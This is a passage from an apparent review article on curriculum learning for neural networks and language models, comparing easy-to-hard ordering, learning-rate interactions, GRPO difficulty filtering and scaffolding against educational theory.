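On CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, ordering examples by difficulty made no detectable difference. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but with 180 pacing functions, some were bound to do so by chance. When the researchers gave ordinary training a comparable number of attempts, no schedule in any order was significantly better. The best average result on CIFAR-10 came from a random order.

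Wu and colleagues then tried two harder conditions, and easy-first order did help in both. One was a short training budget. Easy-first training had an advantage when they cut the run to 1,760 steps (about five passes through the data), and a larger one at 352 steps (about one pass). At 352 steps, the random order also consistently beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from training repeatedly on a small pool of examples, regardless of which examples were in it.

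The other condition was noisy labels. The researchers scrambled the labels of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 images, and easy-first training won by a wide margin at every level. A network that learns from mostly correct labels has great difficulty predicting an incorrect one, so the mislabelled images collect at the difficult end of the list. At 20% and 60% noise, the best pacing functions never reached that end, so the network trained only on clean images for the whole run. This amounts to data cleaning, and it would work equally well with the clean images in any order.

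The pattern held on larger photographs of food, including a set with naturally noisy labels. All of these experiments used image classification, and Wu and colleagues warn against extending the results to dissimilar tasks. However, they chose the two harder conditions with language models in mind, because those models usually see each text once and web text is much noisier than a photograph benchmark. If the results carried over, pretraining would be a good place to use a curriculum.

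### Sorted text in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues present the strongest case that ordering examples from easy to hard helps. They trained over 200 language models on web text, most with 0.5 billion weights and 10 billion tokens of training data. They scored the text in six ways, including document length, vocabulary variety, a standard readability formula, and how much the text shrinks when compressed.

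When the text was strictly sorted, sorting by five of the six scores kept the model ahead of the shuffled baseline until about 4 billion tokens. The gap then narrowed, and most of the curves had converged by the end. Sorting by vocabulary variety worked best. The model's peak accuracy over eight benchmarks was 1.8% above the baseline's, and it reached that peak in 17.9% fewer steps. Sorting by perplexity, which measures how badly another language model predicts the text, helped early in training but hurt later. The researchers suspect that the high-perplexity text left for the end was often low-quality rather than difficult.

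Using the curriculum as a warm-up produced more lasting gains. A model trained on 10 billion sorted tokens and then 10 billion shuffled ones finished up to 3.5% ahead of a model trained only on shuffled text. The gain was 2.0% for a model with 3 billion weights, and about 3.1% when training of the smaller model continued to 100 billion tokens.

The gain may again come from data cleaning, because if the worst text sits at the end of the list, a model that reaches its best checkpoint before the end has not trained on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in three settings by shuffling the text that the sorted run had used up to its best checkpoint and training a new model on it. The new model beat the ordinary baseline, so selection explains part of the gain, but it did not match the sorted run, so order seems to contribute too. The comparison favored the sorted run, however, because the researchers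 made the cut at the point where it scored highest. They also did not test a hard-to-easy schedule, so their results don't show whether the direction mattered.

A technical report on the language model *ZGCM-1* (2026) shows what can happen without such a control. Its developers trained two 7-billion-weight models on 10 billion tokens each, one with shuffled text and one with text sorted from simple to complex vocabulary. The measure is bits per byte, a form of prediction loss, so lower is better:

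| Test | Shuffled | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.99 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| ARC (school science) | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.05 | 1.08 |

Something other than easy-to-hard order probably explains most of the drop from 1.99 to 0.81, although the report credits the ordering with the improvement in coding. The developers sorted only the ordinary prose, and the model got slightly worse on the three general tests. They shuffled the code and mathematics and mixed them in at a fixed rate. They also removed documents with extreme scores, mostly garbled text, but only from the sorted run.

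Elgaar and Amiri cut The Pile, a large mixed corpus, into samples of 2,048 tokens and changed only the order of the samples between runs. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on up to 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words (age of acquisition), word frequency, or the variety of verbs. At 1 billion weights, they had the resources for only the random and verb-variety runs.

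The benefits appeared in small models and faded in larger ones. Random order produced a higher gradient noise scale than sorted order in models with 14 to 70 million weights. In models with up to 160 million weights, it also led to a late breakdown in the output layer, which converts the network's internal state into a probability for every token. In a small network this layer is too narrow to express all the distributions that language requires, and very long training can push it into a degenerate state. The loss then began to rise in the models trained in random order. The sorted runs avoided the breakdown. At 410 million weights the differences had largely disappeared, and Elgaar and Amiri do not count the run with 1 billion weights as evidence of a lasting advantage.

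For the smallest model, 300 billion tokens is more than 20,000 tokens per weight. So the benefit was clearest when a tiny network trained far beyond its capacity. At 60 billion tokens or fewer, results looked similar across the different orders.

The effects on grammar tests were mixed. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 points on average, though not in the 410-million-parameter model. Putting the most varied verbs first instead removed much of that gain, so direction mattered for that score, at least in the small model tested. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points.

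### A score based on childhood

Of these scores, age of acquisition is the most closely tied to human development. It uses published ratings of the age at which people learn some 30,000 English words. The later people learn the words in a sample, the higher its score should be. Sorting samples from low to high should therefore expose the network to words in roughly the order people learn them.

When Elgaar and Amiri looked at low-scoring samples, however, they found a lot of computer code, structured data and specialised vocabulary. This is probably because nobody had such text in mind when collecting the ratings. Few of the words in a program have ratings, and those that do, such as "if", "for" and "return", are ones that children know. The high-scoring samples also included some odd text, such as repetitive keyword lists.

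Sorting by any of the three scores also changed when the model saw each source. In random order, every stretch of training has about the same proportions of web pages, scientific abstracts, code and other sources. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more material from the programming sites GitHub and StackExchange near the start, medical abstracts in the middle and general web pages towards the end. If a model does better under such an order, the cause could be the simplicity of the early words, the early exposure to code, or ending on text that resembles the test. Elgaar and Amiri say their experiments cannot separate these possible causes.

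Age of acquisition correlated with how difficult the text was for the models (about 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and the small models trained on sorted text were more stable. But the order brought no consistent gain or loss on the grammar tests. The researchers also used 14 measurements of the 14-million-weight model's weights to look for distinct phases in its training. The model went through the same phases with every order, including the child-like one, and only the time it spent in each phase changed.

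### The falling learning rate

The learning rate is usually lowered during training, which seriously confounds experiments on example order. Sorting from easy to hard means the model sees the hardest examples only when the learning rate is lowest, whereas shuffling spreads those small late steps over all kinds of text.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, measured how much this matters. They sorted web text from low to high quality, rather than from easy to hard, and trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens. In their standard setting, the learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so the last and best text got steps 300 times smaller than text seen at the peak rate.

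With a constant learning rate, the sorted run reached a much lower loss than the shuffled one. With a falling rate, most of that advantage disappeared, and the further or longer the rate fell, the less was left. The benchmark averages are less tidy:

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Low to high quality |
|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually throughout (cosine) | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Holds steady, then falls | 50.56 | 50.34 |
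| Constant, with the last checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Averaging the last few saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, removes some of the noise that a falling learning rate would otherwise remove, without shrinking the steps. With averaging in place of a falling rate, sorting gains a full point, but only 0.39 over the best shuffled run in the table. Luo and colleagues gained up to about 1.7 points by combining checkpoint averaging with a learning rate that fell to roughly a third of its peak, and by using a more mixed corpus.

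This bears on the disagreement in the section before last. Zhang and colleagues trained with a fixed learning rate, which favours sorted text and also puts the shuffled baseline at a disadvantage, since shuffled training normally does best when the rate falls almost to zero. Their curricula might have a smaller advantage over a baseline with a well-tuned schedule. By contrast, the rate fell to zero for the small-budget image classifiers, so easy-first order gave the easy images the largest steps and hard-first order gave them the smallest. Some of the difference between the two orders could come from that weighting, but testing only one learning-rate schedule cannot show whether it does.

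When the learning rate is set to decay over training, the last examples have much less effect on the model. Pupils' lessons don't lose most of their effect late in the school year because of a setting chosen at the start, so theories of teaching gave researchers no reason to look for this problem. It may explain why so many curriculum experiments found little benefit. Luo and colleagues think it does, at least when examples are sorted by quality.

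### Staged data mixes in current models

Developers of large language models change the data as pretraining proceeds. Elgaar and Amiri report that the makers of Llama 3 adjusted the mix of sources during the run. The OLMo 2 team followed a long stage of general text with a shorter one, called mid-training, that contained a larger share of high-quality sources. Olmo 3 added a stage for long documents.

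People often call this a curriculum, and Luo and colleagues describe it as a successful one. Wu and colleagues had already cited GPT-3 and the earlier text model T5 as evidence that curricula are standard practice in training large language models, though their footnote refers only to the uneven rates at which training drew on different sources. A staged mix differs from an easy-to-hard curriculum because developers choose the late material for being good, scarce or close to what they want the model to do, which doesn't require a difficulty score. The order within a stage is also normally random. The late stage may bring in new data, whereas a pure test of order rearranges a fixed set.

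The reasoning is also different, and in one respect opposite. In school, early lessons matter because later ones build on them. Luo and colleagues argue for placing the best text late because of catastrophic forgetting, so that little training remains to erase it. The resemblance to a syllabus that gets harder is mostly incidental, and arises because the late material often includes mathematics and code.

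Even the rule that the best data should come last depends on the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes over 250 runs that varied both the order of the data and the learning rate. In the main series, a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematics. The runs either saved all the mathematics for the end of this second stage or mixed it with web text earlier. Mixing it in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the stage, but saving it for the end was better when the rate stayed constant and everything else was the same.

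The best combinations kept the rate high after training on mathematics began and lowered it only in the last 10% to 40% of that training. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing.

Other developers have seen the same interaction. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that adding more curated data in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate stayed steady until then. When the rate had been falling all along, the extra curated data slightly lowered the score. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted the same high-quality data into a different tenth of each training run. With a learning rate that drops in steps, the best place could be well before the end. *Puro-2B* (2026), a small model built on a tight budget, used the remedy from Luo and colleagues, finishing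 training with a constant rate and averaging six checkpoints.

### Ordering problems in post-training

A stronger case for easy-to-hard order might come from reasoning tasks, where hard problems contain easier ones. A pupil who cannot do one-step word problems will not manage five-step ones. Post-training also starts from a model that, like a pupil, already has a great deal of knowledge to build on.

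In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 mathematics problems with worked answers. They sorted the problems by ten scores, in both directions. One score was the number of reasoning steps in the solution, as judged by a larger model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on problems sorted by that score, for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

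| Model | Test | Shuffled | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama-8B | MATH | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Gemma-4B | GSM8K | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-4B | MATH | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |

All three models do best on the easier test when they train on hard examples first. On the harder test, two of them do best with easy examples first, and Mistral does best with no ordering. Jia and colleagues conclude that no single curriculum is best in every case, and that whether to start with easy or hard examples depends on the model, the task and the score.

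The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half needs firmer numbers. Each test used 512 problems, so a score near 62% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of problems alone, and variation between training runs adds more. The two-point gap between shuffled and easy-first Llama therefore means very little. The 70.9 is harder to dismiss, but it is the highest score from 20 orderings that the researchers tried on Llama for that test, and the best of 20 scores will tend to overstate the method's benefit.

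A second set of results in the same paper gives a better idea of the noise. Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment with a coarser sort, dividing the problems into three levels of difficulty and shuffling within each. When they measured difficulty by reasoning steps, Llama still scored lower easy-first (64.3) than hard-first (69.9). When they measured it by the model's uncertainty about each token, the gap shrank from 13 points with the fine sort (70.1 easy-first, 56.8 hard-first) to one point with the coarse sort (63.5 and 62.5). If direction had a large and stable effect under that measure, shuffling problems of similar difficulty should not have removed it.

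The paper's general rules also conflict. Its introduction says that easy-first order suits stronger models on simple tasks, and that harder tasks often favour the reverse. But from its results for the problem-difficulty scores, including reasoning steps, it concludes that hard-first order generally does better on simpler tests and easy-first on harder ones. The learning rate fell during these runs too, so the order also determined which problems got the larger update steps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only orders fixed in advance, and that they examined the model's answers and confidence but not the steps of its reasoning.

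Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested the school analogy under what should be ideal conditions. They generated their own problems, so each problem's difficulty was known from its structure and none could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. Some were arithmetic stories in which each step uses the result of the previous one. Others were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The researchers trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion weights on the easier levels and tested them on held-out harder levels. A model that had learned the rules one step at a time should do well on longer chains.

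One study compared random sampling with four schedules, two of which started with the hardest problems, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Every run had the same number of updates. No schedule gave a consistent gain with either method. In one test, the models trained on arithmetic chains of up to five steps and then had to solve chains of 11 or more. The smallest Llama model got 3% of these right before training. After reinforcement learning, it got 27% right with random order and 28% with an easy-to-hard curriculum. A Llama model three times the size got 87% with either order. The curricula also did not change the length of the models' answers.

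The models learned to solve longer chains than any they had practised on, and the order of practice made almost no difference. Mordig and colleagues suggest that order should matter less for models because they may pick up surface patterns where a pupil would learn rules. That would explain the result, but their experiment did not test it, and the rise from 3% to 27% on unseen lengths suggests that the models learned something more general than surface patterns.

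The study by Mordig and colleagues provides the cleanest evidence on fixed ordering in post-training. However, it tested models of modest size on synthetic problems, and they acknowledge that curricula might behave differently with messier language, much larger models or another learning rate. They also compared the models only after a fixed number of updates, so their main comparison could miss a curriculum that sped up learning without improving the final model. Zhang and colleagues found faster learning more consistently than any other effect. Similarly, in the image experiments, ordering clean data from easy to hard helped only when training stopped early.

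## Choosing tasks at the edge of ability

Selection determines which problems a model trains on, usually based on how well the model is doing at the time. An easy-to-hard order only changes when the model trains on each problem, so the weak results for ordering don't show whether selection helps.

Developers who select problems for reinforcement learning mostly look for ones the model solves some of the time. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, connect this practice to the zone of proximal development, which they take to mean that people learn best from tasks neither too easy nor too hard. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who developed the concept in the early 1930s, defined it more specifically.

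### Vygotsky's zone

The zone of proximal development is the gap between what a learner can do alone and with help. Vygotsky gave the example of two children who both perform like typical eight-year-olds when they work alone. An adult then helps them with harder problems, perhaps by asking a leading question or showing the first step. With this help, one child can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other can solve only those meant for nine-year-olds. The first child's zone spans four years and the second child's spans one, a difference that testing them without help would not reveal.

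Vygotsky also distinguished learning from development and argued, in a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, that development lags behind learning. A child who has just mastered the four operations of arithmetic has only begun to develop the more complex thinking that arithmetic makes possible.

Seth Chaiklin argued in *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction* (2003) that most later writers had left out this part of the idea. He found three assumptions in the common reading: that the zone applies to learning any skill, that it mainly shows the value of help from someone more competent, and that it marks where a child will learn most easily. On Chaiklin's account, Vygotsky was explaining how a child passes from one period of development to the next, and what a child could do with help indicated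 which mental functions were still maturing. For teaching a particular skill, Chaiklin preferred other terms, such as "assisted instruction".

In machine learning, a developer has the model try each problem several times and records the share of correct attempts, called the success rate or p. The developer then keeps the problems whose p falls in a middle band, such as 0.3 to 0.7. The model works alone throughout, so the developer never measures what it could do with help, which is half of Vygotsky's definition of the zone of proximal development.

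Suppose a model always fails two problems on its own but would solve the first with a hint. Only the first is in its zone of proximal development, but the developer discards both because both have p = 0. Similarly, a test taken without help would treat Vygotsky's two children as equals. The developer keeps a problem with p = 0.5, which the model can already solve alone, though unreliably.

### The 85 percent rule

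Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, worked out the best difficulty for a simple kind of learner. It sorts stimuli into two classes, for instance by judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Let Δ be how clear the stimulus is. The learner perceives Δ plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Its skill is its precision, β = 1/σ. It makes a mistake when the noise outweighs the signal, so

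error rate = Φ(−βΔ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Learning by gradient descent raises β. How fast it does so depends on how much the error rate falls when β rises slightly:

speed of learning ∝ Δ × φ(βΔ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. If Δ is close to zero, the answer is nearly a coin toss and slightly better precision hardly changes it. If Δ is very large, the learner rarely makes mistakes, so there is little left to gain. To find the best value in between, set the derivative with respect to Δ to zero:

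φ(βΔ) × (1 − β²Δ²) = 0

This gives βΔ = 1 and an error rate of Φ(−1), or 15.87%. Accuracy is therefore about 84%, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85%. As the learner improves, the best stimuli for learning become less clear, but the best error rate stays the same.

The 85% figure depends on the type of noise. The best error rate is 18.39% with Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often than normal noise does, and 25% with Cauchy noise, which produces extreme errors more often still. The optimum is at βΔ = 1 in all three cases, and the error rates differ only because a different share of the noise lies beyond that point. So 85% follows from assuming normal noise and cannot be a general law of learning.

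Wilson and colleagues checked the rule in simulations. In one, a small network judged whether handwritten digits were odd or even, while the program adjusted the difficulty to hold the training error at a chosen level. Networks trained at about 15% error did best on new digits, beating those trained at the worst level by around 10 percentage points. But the researchers tried error levels five points apart, too far apart to distinguish 15.87% from 18.39%. They also simulated how monkeys learn the moving-dots task, but tested no people or animals.

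The derivation assumes two possible answers and one example at a time. Guessing scores 50% on such a task but close to zero on an open-ended mathematics problem, so the figure does not apply to language models. The researchers also point out that not every learner has a best difficulty. A learner with perfect memory that weighed all its evidence by the rules of probability would learn the same from a set of examples in any order.

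### Why group-based training favours the middle

For language models, a preference for middling problems follows from the update rule. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has the model make G attempts at each problem and scales the push on each attempt by its group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

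If all G attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

If attempts succeed independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that a group is informative is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Difficulty also affects how much weight a task has in the update. If a share p of the attempts is correct, and rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)) and each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). Adding up the advantages of the correct attempts and dividing by the total number of attempts gives √(p(1 − p)). *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives the same factor by rewriting the whole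 GRPO objective as a weighted contrast between right and wrong attempts.

| Success rate p | Chance of an informative group, G = 8 | Same, G = 32 | Weight √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The values for 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 mirror those for 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01.

A lot of computation goes into uninformative groups. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) gave an untrained 1.7-billion-weight model eight attempts at each of 37,970 mathematics problems. The model failed every attempt on 34.3% of the problems and succeeded in every attempt on 17.1%, so about half of them would have taught it nothing at first.

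The table also shows that the useful band of difficulty depends on G, which the developer chooses. A problem at p = 0.05 is nearly as likely to be informative with 32 attempts as a problem at p = 0.2 is with eight. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) therefore proposes moving attempts from easier problems to harder ones. For example, suppose a problem with a success rate of 0.5 gets four attempts and one with a success rate of 0.05 gets twelve, instead of eight each. The harder problem's chance of being informative rises from 0.34 to 0.46, and the easier one's falls from 0.99 to 0.88. The expected number of informative groups barely changes, but more of them come from the harder problem.

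The range of useful difficulty shifts as the model improves. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) examines which starting points for practice make the gradient estimate least noisy. Under simplifying assumptions, the best rule is to sample each starting point in proportion to how often the model reaches it, multiplied by the standard deviation of the reward from there. In a small maze, this rule concentrated practice near the goal at first and moved it back towards the start as the model mastered the last steps, producing a progression from easy to hard without any schedule or theory of teaching.

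Bae and colleagues offer another mathematical argument for the middle. They measure how far the ideal trained model would differ from the starting model on a given problem. They state that this distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2λ²), where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The bound is largest at p = 0.5, but it holds only approximately, and only when λ is large. Their exact formula for the distance is

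log(1 − p + p × e^(1/λ)) − p/λ

With λ = 1 and a success rate of p = 0.5, the distance is 0.120, slightly below the supposed minimum of 0.125. With λ = 0.1, the distance is largest near p = 0.1, where problems are hard. The advantage formula therefore gives a better argument for choosing problems of medium difficulty.

### Difficulty filtering at equal cost

Difficulty filtering means training only on problems whose estimated p falls in a chosen band. Bae and colleagues tested it on a model with 3 billion weights. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the program discarded problems outside the band and drew new ones until it had 16 left. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

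| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| p above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Only the hardest or only the easiest removed (six versions) | 23.8 to 25.9 |

A model with 7 billion weights improved from 39.6 to 41.8 with the 0.3 to 0.7 band.

The last row is odd. One of those six versions removed only the problems that the model failed every time. These problems produce no update, so replacing them should have helped or made no difference, but the score fell by 1.4 points. This suggests that differences of a point or two are partly noise. One benchmark seems to have only 30 problems, since its scores move in steps of 3.3 points, and a single answer on it shifts the average by about 0.7 points.

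The filtered runs also generated many attempts that they then discarded, and the table omits this extra work. Training on the narrowest band passed ordinary training's best result in less than half the training steps. Filtering also passed it sooner in clock time, but the narrowest band needed so many extra attempts to fill each batch that its full run took longer.

Any filter needs a way to estimate p. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists trial attempts, the problem's past results, and a trained predictor as the main options. It also points out that p depends on both the problem and the model, so an estimate goes out of date as the model learns.

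In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful comparison that gave every method the same budget of generated tokens. They fixed their hypotheses before each study. At each step, a predictor estimated p for 24 candidate problems from the model's internal state after it had read them. The model then trained on the six problems with estimates closest to 0.5 and two others chosen at random. A control run trained on eight random problems from the same 24.

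Selecting problems raised one model's accuracy by an average of 1.7 points over 54 pairs of runs, and another's by 0.8 points over 60 pairs. Four other models showed no clear gain on the same set of problems. After accounting for the time the predictor took, the gains fell to 1.0 and 0.5 points. The random control did no better than ordinary training, so the benefit came from which problems the filter chose.

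Other changes to training helped nearly as much. With double the learning rate, ordinary training matched the filter on the first model. On the second model, it came within half a point of the filter when the learning rate started at double and fell to zero. When Singh and colleagues trained the first model for twice as long, the filter's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. Selection mostly made learning faster, as easy-first order did in some of the pretraining experiments.

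DAPO, a popular method that generates attempts and then discards uninformative groups, scored 1.8 points below ordinary training when the discarded attempts counted towards its budget. Singh and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 4 billion weights, and did not test Bae's filter.

Koyluoglu reports a better result for selection. He sorted the problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. During training, the program kept estimating how mixed each bin's results were and favoured those with the most mixed results, while returning now and then to bins it had neglected. Koyluoglu compared this with random selection in ten batch designs, tuning the learning rate for each method. His method scored higher in seven designs, and its average lead across all ten was 0.64 points. Its best score was 42.9%, against 41.6% for random selection and 37.5%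 before training. In one design, DAPO scored about the same as his method but generated 2.1 times as many attempts.

The two methods generated the same number of attempts during training, but sorting the problems into bins beforehand took another eight attempts per problem, or about 304,000 in total. That is more than nine times the experiment's largest training budget of 32,000 attempts, though a developer could reuse the bins for many runs of the same model.

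Other results at equal compute are also modest. *C-GRPO* (2026), which adjusts the number of attempts per problem, beat ordinary training by 4.1 and 4.6 points on two benchmarks, but the paper treats these gaps as no larger than the normal variation between runs. Its compute total includes the 38,400 attempts the method used for calibration. In one test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, *VI-CuRL* (Cai and Sugiyama, 2026) compared two earlier selection methods with ordinary training. The method that favours problems with mixed results averaged 31.1 and the one that adjusts difficulty to the model's success averaged 31.0, against 31.6 with no selection.

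### Curiosity and learning progress

Infants also seem to prefer events that are moderately predictable. In 2012 Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of events and recorded when the infants looked away. They were most likely to do so when an event was very predictable or very surprising.

AI researchers have long tried to build a similar curiosity into machines. The simplest way is to reward an agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly. This method has a well-known flaw called the noisy TV problem. A screen of random static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent keeps getting rewarded and may never leave. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent took far longer to learn to reach the goal than it did without the television.

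The usual remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the agent for learning progress, meaning improvement in its predictions. Static brings no improvement, so it earns no reward. There is some evidence that infants do something similar. Francesco Poli and colleagues reported in 2020 that eight-month-olds were more likely to look away when they had less left to learn from a sequence.

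For choosing problems, learning progress is the change in p over time:

progress = |p now − p earlier|

As Koyluoglu notes, using the absolute value also brings back tasks the model is forgetting. This method often selects the same tasks as a preference for middling p, because p tends to change fastest there. The two methods differ on problems the model still usually fails but is beginning to learn.

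Difficulty filtering and learning progress also differ on problems with random rewards, which are difficulty filtering's version of the noisy TV. Suppose a model always writes a correct program, but a faulty test randomly rejects correct programs half the time. The model's success rate stays at 0.5 whatever it learns. With eight attempts per group, 99% of groups contain both passes and failures and so look informative. A filter that favors medium difficulty therefore keeps choosing the problem, even though its rewards are noise. Learning progress on the problem is zero because the success rate doesn't change.

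But measuring progress takes many attempts. With eight attempts at each of two times and p near 0.5, the estimated change has a standard error of 0.25. To detect a rise of 0.05 at two standard errors, a developer would need about 800 attempts at each time. In Koyluoglu's runs, the average problem came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times, so a developer could measure progress only for large groups of similar problems. Random error would also make the faulty test seem to show progress unless the developer averaged over many attempts.

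### Predictions beyond the formula

The advantage formula explains why problems of medium difficulty should help and why the most useful problems should get harder as the model improves. This explanation doesn't require boredom, discouragement or a zone of proximal development, so if filtering problems by difficulty improves training, the improvement is hardly evidence for Vygotsky's theory.

The formula does not predict the results very well either. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the filter increased the share of informative groups in nearly every setting, but accuracy rose in only some settings, and not in those where the share rose most. Koyluoglu found no correlation between the share of uninformative groups his method removed and the gain in accuracy.

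In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the average difficulty of the candidate problems predicted whether the filter would improve accuracy. If the model was likely to fail most of them, choosing problems near p = 0.5 shifted training towards easier ones, and accuracy usually rose. If the model was likely to solve most of them, the same rule shifted training towards harder ones and did not help. The researchers noticed this pattern after the first studies, and five of six later tests confirmed it. On the two models where the filter had worked, aiming for p = 0.25 instead removed the gain. They tried aiming for 0.85 on one of those models, and it worked as well as 0.5.

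The formula gives success rates of 0.25 and 0.75 the same value, so it does not explain this preference for easier problems. The success at 0.85 is weak evidence for Wilson's rule, because 0.5 worked just as well and a target of 0.85 brought no gain on another model. The zone of proximal development does not specify a success rate, though many teachers would expect practice to work better when learners mostly succeed than when they mostly fail.

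Vygotsky's theory makes two predictions that the formula does not. One is that mastering something at the right moment starts a wider development. The evidence so far suggests that selection makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, without visibly expanding the range of problems it can solve. In Koyluoglu's experiments, the model became fully reliable on an average of 21 of 500 test problems per run with his method, compared with 16 with random selection. It had already solved most of these problems at least 12 times out of 16. With either method, the model solved about 36 problems for the first time, and two runs of the same method differed by nearly as many.

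The other prediction concerns problems a model never solves alone. If Vygotsky's distinction applies to models, the problems it can solve with a hint should be more useful for training than those it fails even with one. A filter based on unaided success cannot test this, because both kinds have p = 0 without a hint.

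## Scaffolding: help that is later withdrawn

A model that fails a problem on every attempt may still solve it with a hint. Several research groups now add hints during reinforcement learning and remove them for testing. Machine learning researchers use "scaffolding" to mean many things, but this practice is the closest to the term's meaning in education, where it means temporary help that a tutor adapts to the learner and withdraws as the learner becomes more capable.

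### The tutor and the pyramid

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, introduced the term "scaffolding" after watching a tutor help children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor worked with one child at a time and let the child do as much as possible alone. She tried spoken advice first and used her hands only when that failed, so how much she helped next depended on the child's latest success or failure.

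The researchers identified six things that the tutor did, which Boblett (2012), in *Scaffolding*, lists in her history of the idea:

1. She got the child interested in the task.
2. She simplified it, so that the child had fewer steps to manage at once.
3. She kept the child working towards the goal.
4. She pointed out what mattered, such as a difference between the child's construction and the right one.
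5. She limited the child's frustration.
6. She demonstrated steps for the child to imitate.

Simplifying a task, pointing out errors and demonstrating steps all have counterparts in network training, but arousing interest and limiting frustration do not.

In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, Hendrick calls the 1976 paper descriptive. The paper did not set out to show that children learn more through scaffolding than through other methods, and it did not build on Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. Educators linked scaffolding to the zone after a collection of Vygotsky's writings appeared in English in 1978.

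Later writers treat two conditions as essential. The tutor must keep checking what the learner can do and adjust the help to fit, and must gradually withdraw that help. Boblett says that Bruner and other writers added the withdrawal of support within a few years of the original paper. Pea, who was a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory at the time, thinks the idea was there from the start. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004), he remarks that a parent who went on structuring a task for a child who could already do it would seem strange.

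Pea argues that support counts as scaffolding only if it fades. If it never does, the result is "distributed intelligence, not scaffolded achievement", because the person and the tool are doing the task together. He does not mean this as a criticism, since people could not do many kinds of work without computers. But he wants to know whether pupils who use a scientific distinction when software requires it will still use it without the software.

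### Does fading help pupils?

Computer-based scaffolding, such as prompts that guide a pupil through an investigation, seems to work. *Synthesizing results from empirical research*, published by Brian Belland's group in 2017, pooled 333 outcomes from 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Scaffolding raised scores by 0.46 standard deviations on average. The benefit was about the same whether or not the support changed over time, and regardless of the rule for changing it.

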